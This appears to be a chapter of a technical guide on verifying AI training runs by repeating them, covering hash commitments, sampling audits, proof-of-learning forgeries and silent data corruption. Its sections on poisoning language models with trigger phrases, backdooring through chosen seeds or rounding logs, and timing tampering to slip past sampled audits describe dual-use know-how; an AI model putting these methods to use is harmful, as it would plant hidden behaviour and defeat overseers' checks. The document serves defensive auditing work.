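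RepOps supports the widest range of hardware, but the published evidence for OPEN-1B is weaker than the list of supported devices suggests. Gensyn restarted the run several times on the same cluster and confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes. Rhyner and colleagues note that Gensyn reports no replay on a different number of devices, even though its audit program is meant to repeat the cluster's work on a single device. Anyone can now run that test because the program and checkpoints are public.

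Nobody has yet shown chips from different companies producing identical weights over a complete training run of a leading model. For a model of that size, an auditor can realistically ask for deterministic training and repeat parts of it on the same type of GPU, in a different data centre with different staff.

The trainer has to arrange for identical weights before training begins. Rounding logs, fixed-order kernels and exact sums change the arithmetic of the run, so nobody can add them afterwards. If the trainer used ordinary software and didn't record its versions and layout, the auditor may only be able to compare the runs approximately, even on identical chips.

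## Auditing a training run by repeating it

An auditor who can reproduce a training run bit for bit still needs to know which run to reproduce. If the trainer could choose the data and checkpoints after the audit began, it could show the auditor an untampered run and release a different model. The trainer therefore commits to the data and checkpoints beforehand by publishing their hashes. Changing a file would change its hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so the data can stay private until the auditor needs it.

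*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early version, in which the trainer combines hashes of the training records into a single hash and signs it. A full audit has six steps.

1. **Commit to the plan.** Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the code, data, settings and software versions. The trainer and auditor then draw the seed together.
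2. **Record the run.** The trainer saves and hashes a checkpoint at agreed intervals.
3. **Seal the record.** After the last step, the trainer publishes one hash that covers every checkpoint. The auditor confirms that the released model is the last one.
4. **Repeat the training.** The auditor repeats the whole run, or picks segments at random and repeats those.
5. **Find the first difference.** If the results don't match, the two parties search their records for the first point where they differ.
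6. **Ask a referee.** A third party repeats only the disputed step and establishes who got it wrong.

A checkpoint must contain more than the weights if an auditor is to continue the run exactly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else is needed, including the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data.

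### Finding the first difference

The trainer can combine the checkpoints' hashes in a hash tree. With 1,024 checkpoints, the bottom row has 1,024 hashes. Hashing them in pairs gives a row of 512, then 256, and so on up to a single hash, the root. A change to any checkpoint changes the root, so the trainer only has to publish the root.

Suppose the trainer and auditor start from the same weights but end with different roots, and their runs first differ at checkpoint 700. They compare their hashes covering the first half of the checkpoints. If the hashes differ, the first difference is in that half; otherwise, it is in the second half. They then repeat the comparison within the half that contains the first difference.

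| Comparison | Checkpoints covered | Result | Checkpoints left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | Match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | Match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | Match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | Match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | Match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | Match | 699–700 |
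| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

After ten comparisons, the parties know that they agree on checkpoint 699 and disagree on checkpoint 700. If the checkpoints are 100 training steps apart, both parties repeat those steps and hash the state after each one. They then need at most seven more comparisons to find the first step where the hashes differ.

All 1,024 hashes take up only 32 kilobytes, so the parties could also exchange the whole list. Arun and colleagues do this in Verde, where each list has fewer than 100 hashes and one exchange is quicker than several rounds. The tree is still useful for the commitment, because the trainer can later prove that a checkpoint was in the sealed record by revealing ten other hashes.

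Saving fewer checkpoints means repeating more training when there is a dispute. In Verde, both parties save N checkpoints during the run. They then repeat the disputed interval, saving N more checkpoints within it, and keep narrowing the interval this way until they reach a single step. The repeated training adds up to 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1) of the run, which is about 5% with 20 checkpoints and 1% with 100. For a model with eight billion parameters in 32-bit format, 20 copies of the weights take 640 gigabytes and 100 copies take 3.2 terabytes.

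A referee with an ordinary computer may be unable to repeat even one training step of a large model. Arun and colleagues therefore have both parties hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. The referee repeats only the first operation for which the parties have the same inputs but different outputs, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. Hawkeye, the tensor-core simulator, is promising for this check because it is fast enough to repeat a single operation, though too slow to repeat a whole run.

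The referee reaches the right result if at least one party is honest. If every party is dishonest and they all disagree, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's wrong result. The search needs the trainer's cooperation, so in Srivastava and colleagues' procedure, a trainer who doesn't reveal a requested hash by the deadline fails the audit. The procedure also protects trainers, since an auditor can't accuse one of cheating without identifying a step that the referee can check.

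### Repeating part of the run

Repeating whole training runs is rarely affordable. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that to repeat every model's training, a government would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. An auditor can instead choose some segments of the run, repeat each from the trainer's own checkpoint, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

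If a run has N segments, k of them are tampered with and the auditor repeats s different segments chosen at random, the chance of catching the trainer is

P(caught) = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of size a, and the fraction is the chance that none of the chosen segments was tampered with. With one tampered segment, the formula reduces to s/N. The table gives results for a run with 1,000 segments.

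| Tampered segments | Chance of catching the trainer with 100 segments | Segments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 29 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a trainer who cheats throughout the run, for example by skipping a tenth of the work, but poor at catching a single change. If someone plants a backdoor in segment 400, the remaining 600 segments can be honest training that starts from the backdoored weights, and repeating them will not reveal the backdoor.

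A backdoor doesn't need many steps. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and added documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. The model learned this within 300 steps. In a run like Gensyn's reproducible training of OPEN-1B, 300 steps would fill three of the 810 segments between published checkpoints. An auditor who repeated a random 10% of the segments would have a 27% chance of including at least one of those three. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to repeat about 510 segments.

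Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, which also gives an attacker a reason to act late. The auditor should therefore always repeat the last part of the run and all of the fine-tuning (the shorter training that follows the main run), and sample the rest at random. The random sample is still necessary because an attacker who knows the rule can plant the backdoor just before the part that the auditor always repeats.

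The auditor has to choose the random segments after the trainer has sealed the record, since a trainer who knew which segments would be repeated could tamper with the others. Xia and colleagues propose taking the random numbers from a public service that publishes new ones at fixed times. The trainer must also be allowed to seal the record only once. If the trainer tampers with ten of 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 100, the tampering goes undetected 35% of the time, so a trainer who could seal the record repeatedly would need about three attempts on average to escape detection.

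### Using the training record to choose segments

Xia and colleagues tried to improve on choosing steps at random by using figures that trainers already record. Their system ranks steps by how unusual the change in loss and the size of the weight update are. It takes most of its sample from the top 15% and the rest from the whole run.

They tested this by tampering with five of the 200 steps in fine-tuning runs of a seven-billion-parameter model. When the tampering quadrupled the learning rate, the top 15% contained three of the five altered steps in all three runs. The auditor needed to select 19 steps for a 90% chance of including an altered one, compared with 74 for a purely random choice. But when the tampering skipped the weight update, the top 15% contained only one of the 15 altered steps across three runs. In two of those runs, the auditor needed 92 steps, more than with random choice.

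In timed audits of a smaller model, the ranking cut the median time by 49% and 67% for the two learning-rate attacks but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues chose how many steps to check using their knowledge of where the tampering was, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The trainer also supplies the figures and can report normal-looking ones for a tampered step. The ranking can reasonably supplement random sampling, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it to find a careful attacker.

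### What an audit costs

Training OPEN-1B took about 32,000 H100-hours. The table assumes a rental price of $3 an hour and that the auditor works at the same speed as the trainer.

| Audit of OPEN-1B | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-step segment | 40 | $120 |
| 81 random segments, or 10% | 3,200 | $9,600 |
| 252 random segments, for a 95% chance if eight are tampered | 10,000 | $30,000 |
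| The whole run | 32,000 | $96,000 |

One H100 would need more than three and a half years to repeat the run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If the volunteers picked segments at random, they would need about 5,900 checks on average to cover all 810, because many checks would be duplicates. Assigning the segments would avoid this duplication.

About four-fifths of the $96,000 pays for making the results match on different kinds of hardware. With ordinary deterministic settings and identical GPUs, the training and a complete audit might each have cost around $20,000. An owner who mainly suspects an intruder at one data centre, rather than a flaw in the GPU, should choose the cheaper option.

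If a leading model's training cost $100 million in computing, repeating a 10% sample would cost about $10 million, and repeating all of it would cost about as much as the original run. The auditor wouldn't need a cluster as large as the trainer's, because separate segments can run at different times or in different places.

Auditing fine-tuning can take much less computation. Xia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model at 3.47 seconds a step, so repeating a 300-step run takes 17 minutes on one GPU. At this scale, an auditor might as well repeat the whole run, because checking only a sample of steps saves less than it seems to. In one test with 100 steps and a checkpoint after every five, the auditor selected ten steps to check. Because each check starts from an earlier checkpoint, the auditor had to repeat 34 steps to check the first eight, which took 40% as long as the original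 training. At the eighth, the auditor found that the trainer had reported an update of size zero when the true size was 0.085.

Cryptographic proofs could let the auditor avoid repeating the training run, because checking a proof is quick. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the task itself.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

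Auditors prefer exact matches and random samples largely because an earlier scheme failed. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was meant to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen it. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model trained on in between. A verifier repeats the largest weight updates from each pass through the data and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights.

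The scheme allowed small differences so that the verifier could use a different type of GPU. The verifier checked the largest updates because honest training mostly makes small updates, while a forger would need some large ones to reach the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, disputed this within months. Their forger starts with the stolen weights and invents a series of closely spaced intermediate checkpoints. The forger then slightly alters the training data until a training step from each checkpoint ends within the permitted distance of the next one.

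A team that included several of the scheme's inventors examined this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that it worked only if the verifier allowed long intervals between checkpoints and a correspondingly large tolerance, so shorter intervals would stop it. But they also produced forgeries that worked with different settings and took a fraction of the computation. One weakness was the tolerance, which left room for false updates. The other was the rule for choosing which updates to check, because a forger who knows that the verifier will repeat only the largest can include some large honest updates and keep the false ones small.

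Exact matching closes the first gap, and choosing segments at random after the record is sealed closes the second. Neither verifies the starting values, so a thief could declare the stolen weights to be the random starting values, train for a few more steps and present a record in which every step is correct. The auditor therefore has to derive the starting values from the agreed seed. If the run starts from an existing model, Jia and colleagues require a separate record of that model's training. Without one, an audit of the fine-tuning cannot detect backdoors in the original.

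Some recent systems still accept small differences between runs. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee repeat outsourced training and treats slightly different results from different chips as honest. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state. *SciCheck* (2026) repeats short stretches of training and uses a statistical model to judge whether the whole run looks genuine. These checks are easier to apply to ordinary training, but tampering can pass if its effects are small enough to fall within the tolerance.

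### Verifying the training data

A regulator may want to know what data a model learned from without repeating much of its training. Choi and colleagues found that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For each checkpoint, the auditor takes a small sample of the data that the trainer reports using just before it, and compares the model's loss on that sample with its loss on data held back from training. If the loss on the sample isn't lower, the model probably didn't train on the reported data at that point.

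Testing 1% of the data in this way adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. In experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the test exposed invented checkpoints and a record made by joining two different runs. It could also detect that the trainer had left out 5% of a segment's data.

The test can't find extra data, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Repeating the affected segment of training does reveal extra data, but the auditor has to choose the right segment. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't yet find inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts.

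These methods also appear in plans for international agreements on AI. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are working on. Each developer would keep a record of how each snapshot was produced, and inspectors would repeat selected segments of the training run.

Developers would be unwilling to give a rival country's inspectors their weights and data. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating the run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the inspectors see only the result. Both sides would then have to agree on the cluster's chips. Exact matching may be impossible if one country trains on Nvidia chips and the other on Huawei chips, since the papers on RepOps and CertiSum report no tests on Huawei chips. Repetition also checks only the runs that a country declares. To find a secret run, inspectors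 would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing.

### Poisoned data

If the agreed data contains malicious documents, the trainer and auditor will both train on them and get the same backdoored model. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs surprisingly few of them. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

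The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

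These models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. But if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger models won't be safer, because attackers can add documents to public websites that developers collect text from. OPEN-1B's data contains 332 million documents, so 250 would be fewer than one in a million. Donaghy and colleagues say auditors can now detect backdoors from undisclosed data, but auditors can't detect backdoors from disclosed data by repeating the training.

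If someone later discovers a trigger phrase, anyone with the committed data can search it for the documents responsible, and the commitment means the trainer can't remove them without being detected. An auditor can also download the data from its original publishers instead of copying the trainer's files. This reveals poison that someone added at the trainer's end, but not poison that was already in the published data.

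### Why the parties should draw the seed together

Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with its random starting values, then training it honestly on clean data. If a cryptographic assumption holds, nobody can efficiently distinguish the tampered values from random ones, even with access to the complete model and its training data. Their construction covers simple models in which some random values stay fixed throughout training, so it doesn't directly apply to language models, where training changes all the weights.

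An auditor who accepts a file of starting weights from the trainer will start from the same backdoored values and get a match. The remedy is to generate the values from a seed that neither party controls, using a public algorithm:

1. The trainer commits to the code, data and settings.
2. The trainer and auditor each pick a random number and publish its hash.
3. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
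4. They hash the two numbers together to get the seed.

The seed is unpredictable if at least one of the two parties picked its number honestly. The second party to reveal its number can calculate the seed first and might back out if the seed is inconvenient, so refusing to reveal has to count as failing the audit. Unlike the seed of a Bitcoin wallet, this seed can be public once both parties have committed to their numbers.

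The trainer has to fix the data before the seed because the seed also determines the data's order. An attacker who chooses the order can steer the weights without adding any documents. Choi and colleagues prevent this by calculating the seed from hashes of all the data, so changing one document changes the whole order.

They also mix in a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. This gives the trainer about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Searching for starting values with some rare property could be practical, at least for a small model, because it requires no training. Choosing by the finished model's behaviour takes much more computation, since every attempt requires a full run. A trainer who completes 16 runs and keeps the most convenient one can get only a result that occurs in about one run in 16.

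Even with a jointly drawn seed, the trainer can abandon an unwelcome run and ask for another seed. Developers often have good reasons to start again. For example, Gensyn changed OPEN-1B's design after gradients in an earlier run began to grow about 116 billion tokens into training. The auditor should therefore record every run the trainer starts and ask why it abandoned any of them. Gensyn chose OPEN-1B's seed itself, but it probably did not search among seeds, because it used 42, a number common in programming examples. It could still have tried different settings with that seed.

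### Manipulated rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues' rounding log also lets the trainer choose how some values are rounded. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU in advance can work out where the auditor will have to follow the log. With n such places, the trainer has 2^n possible sets of rounding decisions, and could try many of them and keep a model it likes.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't produce an arbitrary backdoor, because every candidate still results from the agreed data and settings. They also argue that the small number of corrections limits the choice, but this is less convincing for a long run. 25 corrections in a single step already allow 33 million combinations, and a full run has thousands of steps. The practical limit is the computation needed to train and test each candidate. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what properties a trainer could select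 in this way.

An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing the GPU after the trainer has sealed the log. The auditor's software should also use the log only when the value it computed is close to a halfway point, and raise an alarm if it needs far more corrections than usual.

### What repetition does catch

Repetition is most useful against tampering that affects only one side. If an intruder replaces a data file on the trainer's cluster, an auditor using the committed file will get different weights. The same applies if an employee alters the code on one cluster, malware changes the saved weights, or a trainer secretly adds data or skips steps. A full repeat detects any such change that affects the result, however small, and a partial repeat does so if it includes the affected segment.

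The auditor should build the software independently from the source code that matches the committed hash. Running the trainer's ready-made package is convenient, but a backdoor in one of its libraries will then affect both runs.

A machine-learning compiler translates a model's operations into code for a specific chip, and a tampered one could change the training in the way that Thompson's compiler changed the login program. An auditor who repeats the run with the same compiler will miss the change because both runs will contain it. Using a different compiler will reveal it, but only if honest runs give identical results with both compilers, which requires something like RepOps. Verde's search can then trace the difference to a single operation.

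A compiler can also add a backdoor when the developer prepares the finished model for use. Repeating the training won't reveal this because the weights are still correct. The developer has to compare the compiled program too, as with any other software build.

### Who repeats training in practice

Gensyn has made the most extensive public effort by releasing what outsiders need to repeat OPEN-1B's training. It also checked the run after each restart by repeating training steps. These checks were a good test of reproducibility but a weak test for tampering, because the same company repeated the steps on the same cluster.

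The earlier training-verification systems that Xia and colleagues compare with theirs are research proposals, not checks that a leading AI developer carries out. A developer could repeat parts of its training on separate infrastructure without announcing it. Outsiders could credit such a check only if the developer published the sealed hash before the audit and also disclosed how many segments were repeated and who ran them.

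## Comparing the outputs and acting on a mismatch

A company that repeats its own builds or training runs often has one server collect the hashes and report whether they match. An attacker who controls that server can make it report a match every time.

In the earlier example, three independent environments each have a 1% chance of compromise, so the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. If one server with the same 1% chance compares their results, an attacker needs to compromise only that server and the environment whose file the company releases, and the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. Adding a fourth environment wouldn't lower it. If the server also stores the file for release, the attacker can swap the file after a genuine match, so compromising the server is enough and the chance rises to 1 in 100.

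### Comparing without a central server

For keys and occasional releases, two people can compare hashes, each reading from a separate screen. One should read the first half aloud and the other the second, because someone who only has to say "yes" may stop paying attention.

Software with thousands of packages needs an automatic method, such as having users' computers check each download against the signed results of several rebuilders. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes the small files Debian uses for this, which record the source, tools and hashes of each build. Debian already hosted over 20 million of them, but Lamb and Zacchiroli warn that a central service for distributing them is an obvious target. An attacker who controlled the service couldn't forge the signatures but could withhold results that disagree. Users should therefore require a minimum number of matching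 results and not count a missing result as a match.

An attacker who steals a verifier's signing key can sign a false hash and show it to a single victim, so nobody else notices. A public append-only log makes this harder. The log's operator puts all results into a hash tree, like the one a trainer can use for checkpoints, and regularly publishes the root. Each new root comes with a short proof that the tree still contains every earlier entry, so the operator can't quietly delete or change one. If users accept only results that are in the log, the attacker has to publish the false hash where the real verifier can see it. Somebody still has to read the log, because false entries look like any others. Users or independent monitors also have to compare roots, because the operator could show different logs to different people. Major web browsers already require logs of this kind for website certificates.

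All these methods need a cryptographic hash. Systems that look for hardware faults often use quicker fingerprints that an attacker could defeat. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs part of each training step twice and combines the numbers in each result with XOR. An attacker can change two numbers together without changing such a fingerprint, since 5 XOR 3 and 4 XOR 2 both give 6. A second fingerprint, which also depends on each number's position, makes accidental matches rarer but isn't meant to stop an attacker.

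### Committing before revealing

A verifier who sees another's hash first can copy it. A lazy verifier would save the cost of the computation, and a dishonest one could hide a different result. The remedy is for everyone to commit first, as a trainer and auditor do when they draw a seed together:

1. Each verifier finishes the computation and hashes the output.
2. Each verifier hashes that value together with the verifier's name and a new random number, and publishes the result as a commitment.
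3. When all the commitments are public, the verifiers reveal their output hashes and random numbers.
4. Everyone checks these against the commitments and then compares the output hashes.

The commitment needs the random number because a verifier with a few candidate hashes could otherwise test which one matched it. It also needs the name, or another verifier could republish the commitment and later copy the revealed values. Refusing to reveal has to count as a failure, as it does with the seed.

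Commitments don't stop verifiers from sharing results privately. They also come too late if the publisher has already released the file, because a verifier can hash it without rebuilding it. To prevent this, the publisher can send the source to the verifiers first and release the finished file after they have committed.

### Checking the file that people will use

A tampered machine can do the computation correctly, show the right hash and then output a different file. An attacker can also swap the file during copying or storage. The machine that uses the file should therefore compute the last hash. A signing device should hash the program just before signing it, and a server should hash a model's weights as it loads them.

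The same goes for any later conversion. If a developer compresses one of two matching sets of weights to run on cheaper chips, the match doesn't cover the compressed version, so the developer has to compress the weights in both environments and compare those results too.

### Devices that misbehave after testing

Comparing every output doubles the work, so an operator may prefer to test a device occasionally. In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues describe two types of tampered chip that can pass such tests. A "time bomb" gives wrong outputs after a certain number of uses, and a "cheat code" triggers wrong outputs for particular inputs. If a chip is wrong on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding the problem. If the trigger is a single 128-bit value, random tests will almost certainly miss it.

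Comparing every output catches the first wrong one, unless the other device produces the same wrong output. Two chips of the same design may well contain the same trigger, but an operator can reduce the chance that it activates in both at once by giving them different histories. When Debian tests whether packages are reproducible, it sets the clock of the second build 18 months ahead. Debian does this to find harmless differences, but it would also expose a backdoor set to start between the two dates.

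In *Private Circuits III*, Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016) designed a defence that works even if one malicious manufacturer made nearly all the chips. Only a small component called the master has to be trustworthy.

1. The master splits each input into random-looking shares for a group of three chips, which compute the result together. No chip receives the real input, so an attacker can't send it a cheat code. The numbers also look the same in tests as in real use.
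2. Before using the system, the owner tests each group a secret, random number of times, up to a maximum of t.
3. Several groups then do every real computation, and the master accepts the majority result.
4. The owner stops after n uses, where n is much smaller than t.

Keeping the number of tests secret protects against time bombs. Suppose t is a million and n is 1,000. A bomb that goes off during testing is detected, and one that goes off after the last use does no harm. The manufacturer therefore has to set the bomb to go off within a window of 1,000 uses without knowing where the window starts, so the chance of success with a single device is at most 1 in 1,000.

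To corrupt the majority result, bombs have to go off in at least half of the groups during those 1,000 uses. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, give the upper limit for λ groups as

P(wrong output) ≤ (4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉

With five groups, this is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million.

Bronchain and colleagues built a prototype that encrypts data. They calculated that 13 groups could encrypt one gigabit after a week of testing, with at most a 2⁻⁸⁹ chance of a wrong output. They appear to have assumed links between the chips 20 times faster than the prototype's. At the prototype's speed, their formula gives a limit of about 2⁻⁵⁹. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, so anyone building such a system should recalculate the limits from the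 corrected version.

Chakraborty and colleagues studied a simpler method that uses ordinary chips and only compares their outputs. They proved that with 12 copies, each tested up to T times, the master will almost certainly catch chips that are wrong on much more than 1/T of inputs. They conjecture that two copies are enough. But the inputs have to be random and independent, so the method can't protect a signing device that accepts messages from strangers, because an attacker could send a message that triggers the tampered behavior. Neither method protects against a chip that leaks secrets by radio or another physical route.

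### What to do after a mismatch

1. Stop the release. Nobody should sign or install the file, or send money to the address, until someone has explained the difference.
2. Keep both environments unchanged. Disconnect them from any network but leave them running, and copy their memory, disks and outputs.
3. Check the recorded inputs, then repeat the computation several times in each environment.
4. Run it in a third environment that has as little as possible in common with the other two.
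5. Find the first point at which the computations differ.
6. Fix the cause and repeat the whole comparison before releasing anything.

Much of the practical experience with mismatches comes from companies that train large AI models. They have to find GPUs that occasionally give a wrong result without reporting an error, a problem known as silent data corruption (SDC).

Rebooting a machine after a mismatch can hide the cause. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one faulty GPU at ByteDance passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later. A reboot can also erase malware that exists only in memory. Monitoring can hide a fault too. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other faulty GPUs whose error rates fell when researchers added detailed monitoring. The manufacturer may not be able to reproduce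 the fault either. According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips that Google returned for analysis.

A matching repeat does little to rule out a fault, because some faults appear only rarely. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, it would take about 150 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. Zheng and colleagues found some faults that recurred in every repeat and others that recurred in only one in 100 million. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs, the next two were normal, and four later runs failed again at different steps.

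ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, splits a cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. If their results differ, it runs a third copy on spare healthy machines to break the tie. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that voting fails if every copy has the same corruption, but consider this unlikely because GPU faults are rare and independent. Deliberate tampering is more likely to affect several machines in the same way, so a two-to-one result shows which environment to examine first but doesn't prove that the other two are right.

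The first difference is the most useful clue because later ones may only be its consequences. In one ByteDance run, a GPU corrupted a table used to distribute data within the model. The program crashed a few lines later with a message about mismatched sizes, so engineers suspected the code at that point, although it was correct. Recording a hash after every operation can locate the first difference, but it made a run take almost eight times as long. SDCHunter first hashes only the data that groups of GPUs pass to one another, which adds less than 4% to the running time, and then examines the suspect group in detail.

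A mismatch may have a cause other than faulty hardware or an attack. Lei and colleagues traced one apparent hardware fault to a bug in the training software, which had written data to the wrong part of memory. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out that the checking system itself can also be faulty. In *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) argue that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether its cause was malicious, so people shouldn't trust the file either way.

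### Unanimity or a majority

Suppose an organisation releases an output only if at least k of n environments agree on it. An attacker then has to compromise k environments in the same way to release a false output, and disrupt n − k + 1 to block a correct one.

| Rule with five environments | Compromised environments needed for a false release | Compromised environments needed to block a release |
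|---|---|---|
| All five must match | 5 | 1 |
| Four must match | 4 | 2 |
| Three must match | 3 | 3 |

Requiring every verifier to agree is best for a new key, since the owner loses little by waiting another day. It is riskier for an urgent security update, because an attacker who controls one verifier could keep every user on the vulnerable version. Requiring four out of five to agree is a reasonable compromise for such updates. ByteDance can follow the majority and continue training without the suspect machines, because it is mainly looking for faults and an idle cluster is expensive.

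Under any of these rules, someone should investigate every mismatch, even if the release goes ahead. The organisation should also decide in advance who can override the rule, since staff with a deadline will be tempted to dismiss a mismatch as a glitch.

Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a more open arrangement, in which users trust the hash reported by more than half of a loose community of builders. If anyone can join anonymously, one attacker can register enough builders to form a majority.

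### Why most alarms are harmless

Suppose a company makes a million comparisons. Harmless faults cause a mismatch in 1% of them, and tampering causes a mismatch in 0.01%. That makes 10,000 mismatches from harmless faults and 100 from tampering, so only about 1% of mismatches are due to tampering.

Repeating the computation after each alarm can change this figure a great deal, depending on which problems recur:

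| What recurs | Attacks among alarms that recur | Attacks among alarms that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of harmless faults and all tampering | 100 of 200, or 50% | None of 9,900 |
| A tenth of harmless faults always, the rest 1% of the time, and all tampering | 100 of 1,190, or 8% | None of 8,910 |
| 1% of harmless faults and half of the tampering | 50 of 150, or 33% | 50 of 9,950, or 0.5% |

In the first row, the ideal case, one repeat raises the share of attacks from 1% to 50%. In the second row, some harmless causes recur every time, as a timestamp in a build would. Repeats alone could never raise the share above 9%, so someone has to find and remove those causes. In the third row, some tampering acts only once, as malware might if it detected an investigation. Staff who dismissed a mismatch because the repeat matched would miss half of the attacks.

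Staff who dismiss every alarm will be right 99% of the time, so they soon learn to ignore alarms. The best remedy is to reduce harmless mismatches. If the company cut them from 1% to 0.01%, it would have 200 alarms to investigate instead of 10,100, and half of the 200 would be attacks. Making a computation deterministic improves security because it reduces harmless mismatches, and it also makes debugging easier. Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training reduced debugging time by 70% at ByteDance without measurably slowing training. Managers can also occasionally plant a false mismatch to see whether anyone responds.

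### How often hardware makes mistakes

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres causes silent data corruption. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine. Meta (2025) also estimates that about one in 1,000 devices is affected. In Google's tests, a typical faulty processor gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours. Faulty AI accelerators did so slightly more often while training models.

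Judging by these figures, hardware faults rarely cause a mismatch in a short computation. If two randomly chosen machines each run for an hour, the chance that either makes such an error is roughly 1 in 600,000. Laptops may differ from Google's servers, but if an owner's two laptops show different keys and typing errors aren't the cause, a software problem or tampering is more likely than a hardware fault.

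Large training runs are more likely to encounter faults because they use thousands of chips for months. Lei and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have about one every eight days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Google of one incident every week or two while training Gemini. It also reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption.

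Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped above ten million.

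Only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible failure, so counting interruptions misses most of them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that corruption can shift a model's weights while the loss stays about the same, so a training run that looks normal can still fail a hash comparison.

At ByteDance's average rate, a run the size of OPEN-1B, which took 32,000 GPU-hours, would have about a 1.6% chance of an incident. If an auditor repeated the whole run, the chance of an incident in at least one of the two runs would be about 3%. In a run of ten million GPU-hours, the trainer and auditor could each expect about five incidents. Unless they corrected errors along the way, they would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting the same final weights, even if both were honest. ByteDance's rate fell as it removed faulty GPUs, but at the rate for the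 second half of the period, the chance of matching weights would still be about 0.3%.

Trainers of large models therefore need to compare results during the run. Meta describes a method in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps. If the results differ, training stops and resumes on other machines while engineers examine the ones that produced the mismatch. Meta says this requires extra hardware and major changes to the training software. The method also wouldn't stop an insider who controls both sets of machines.

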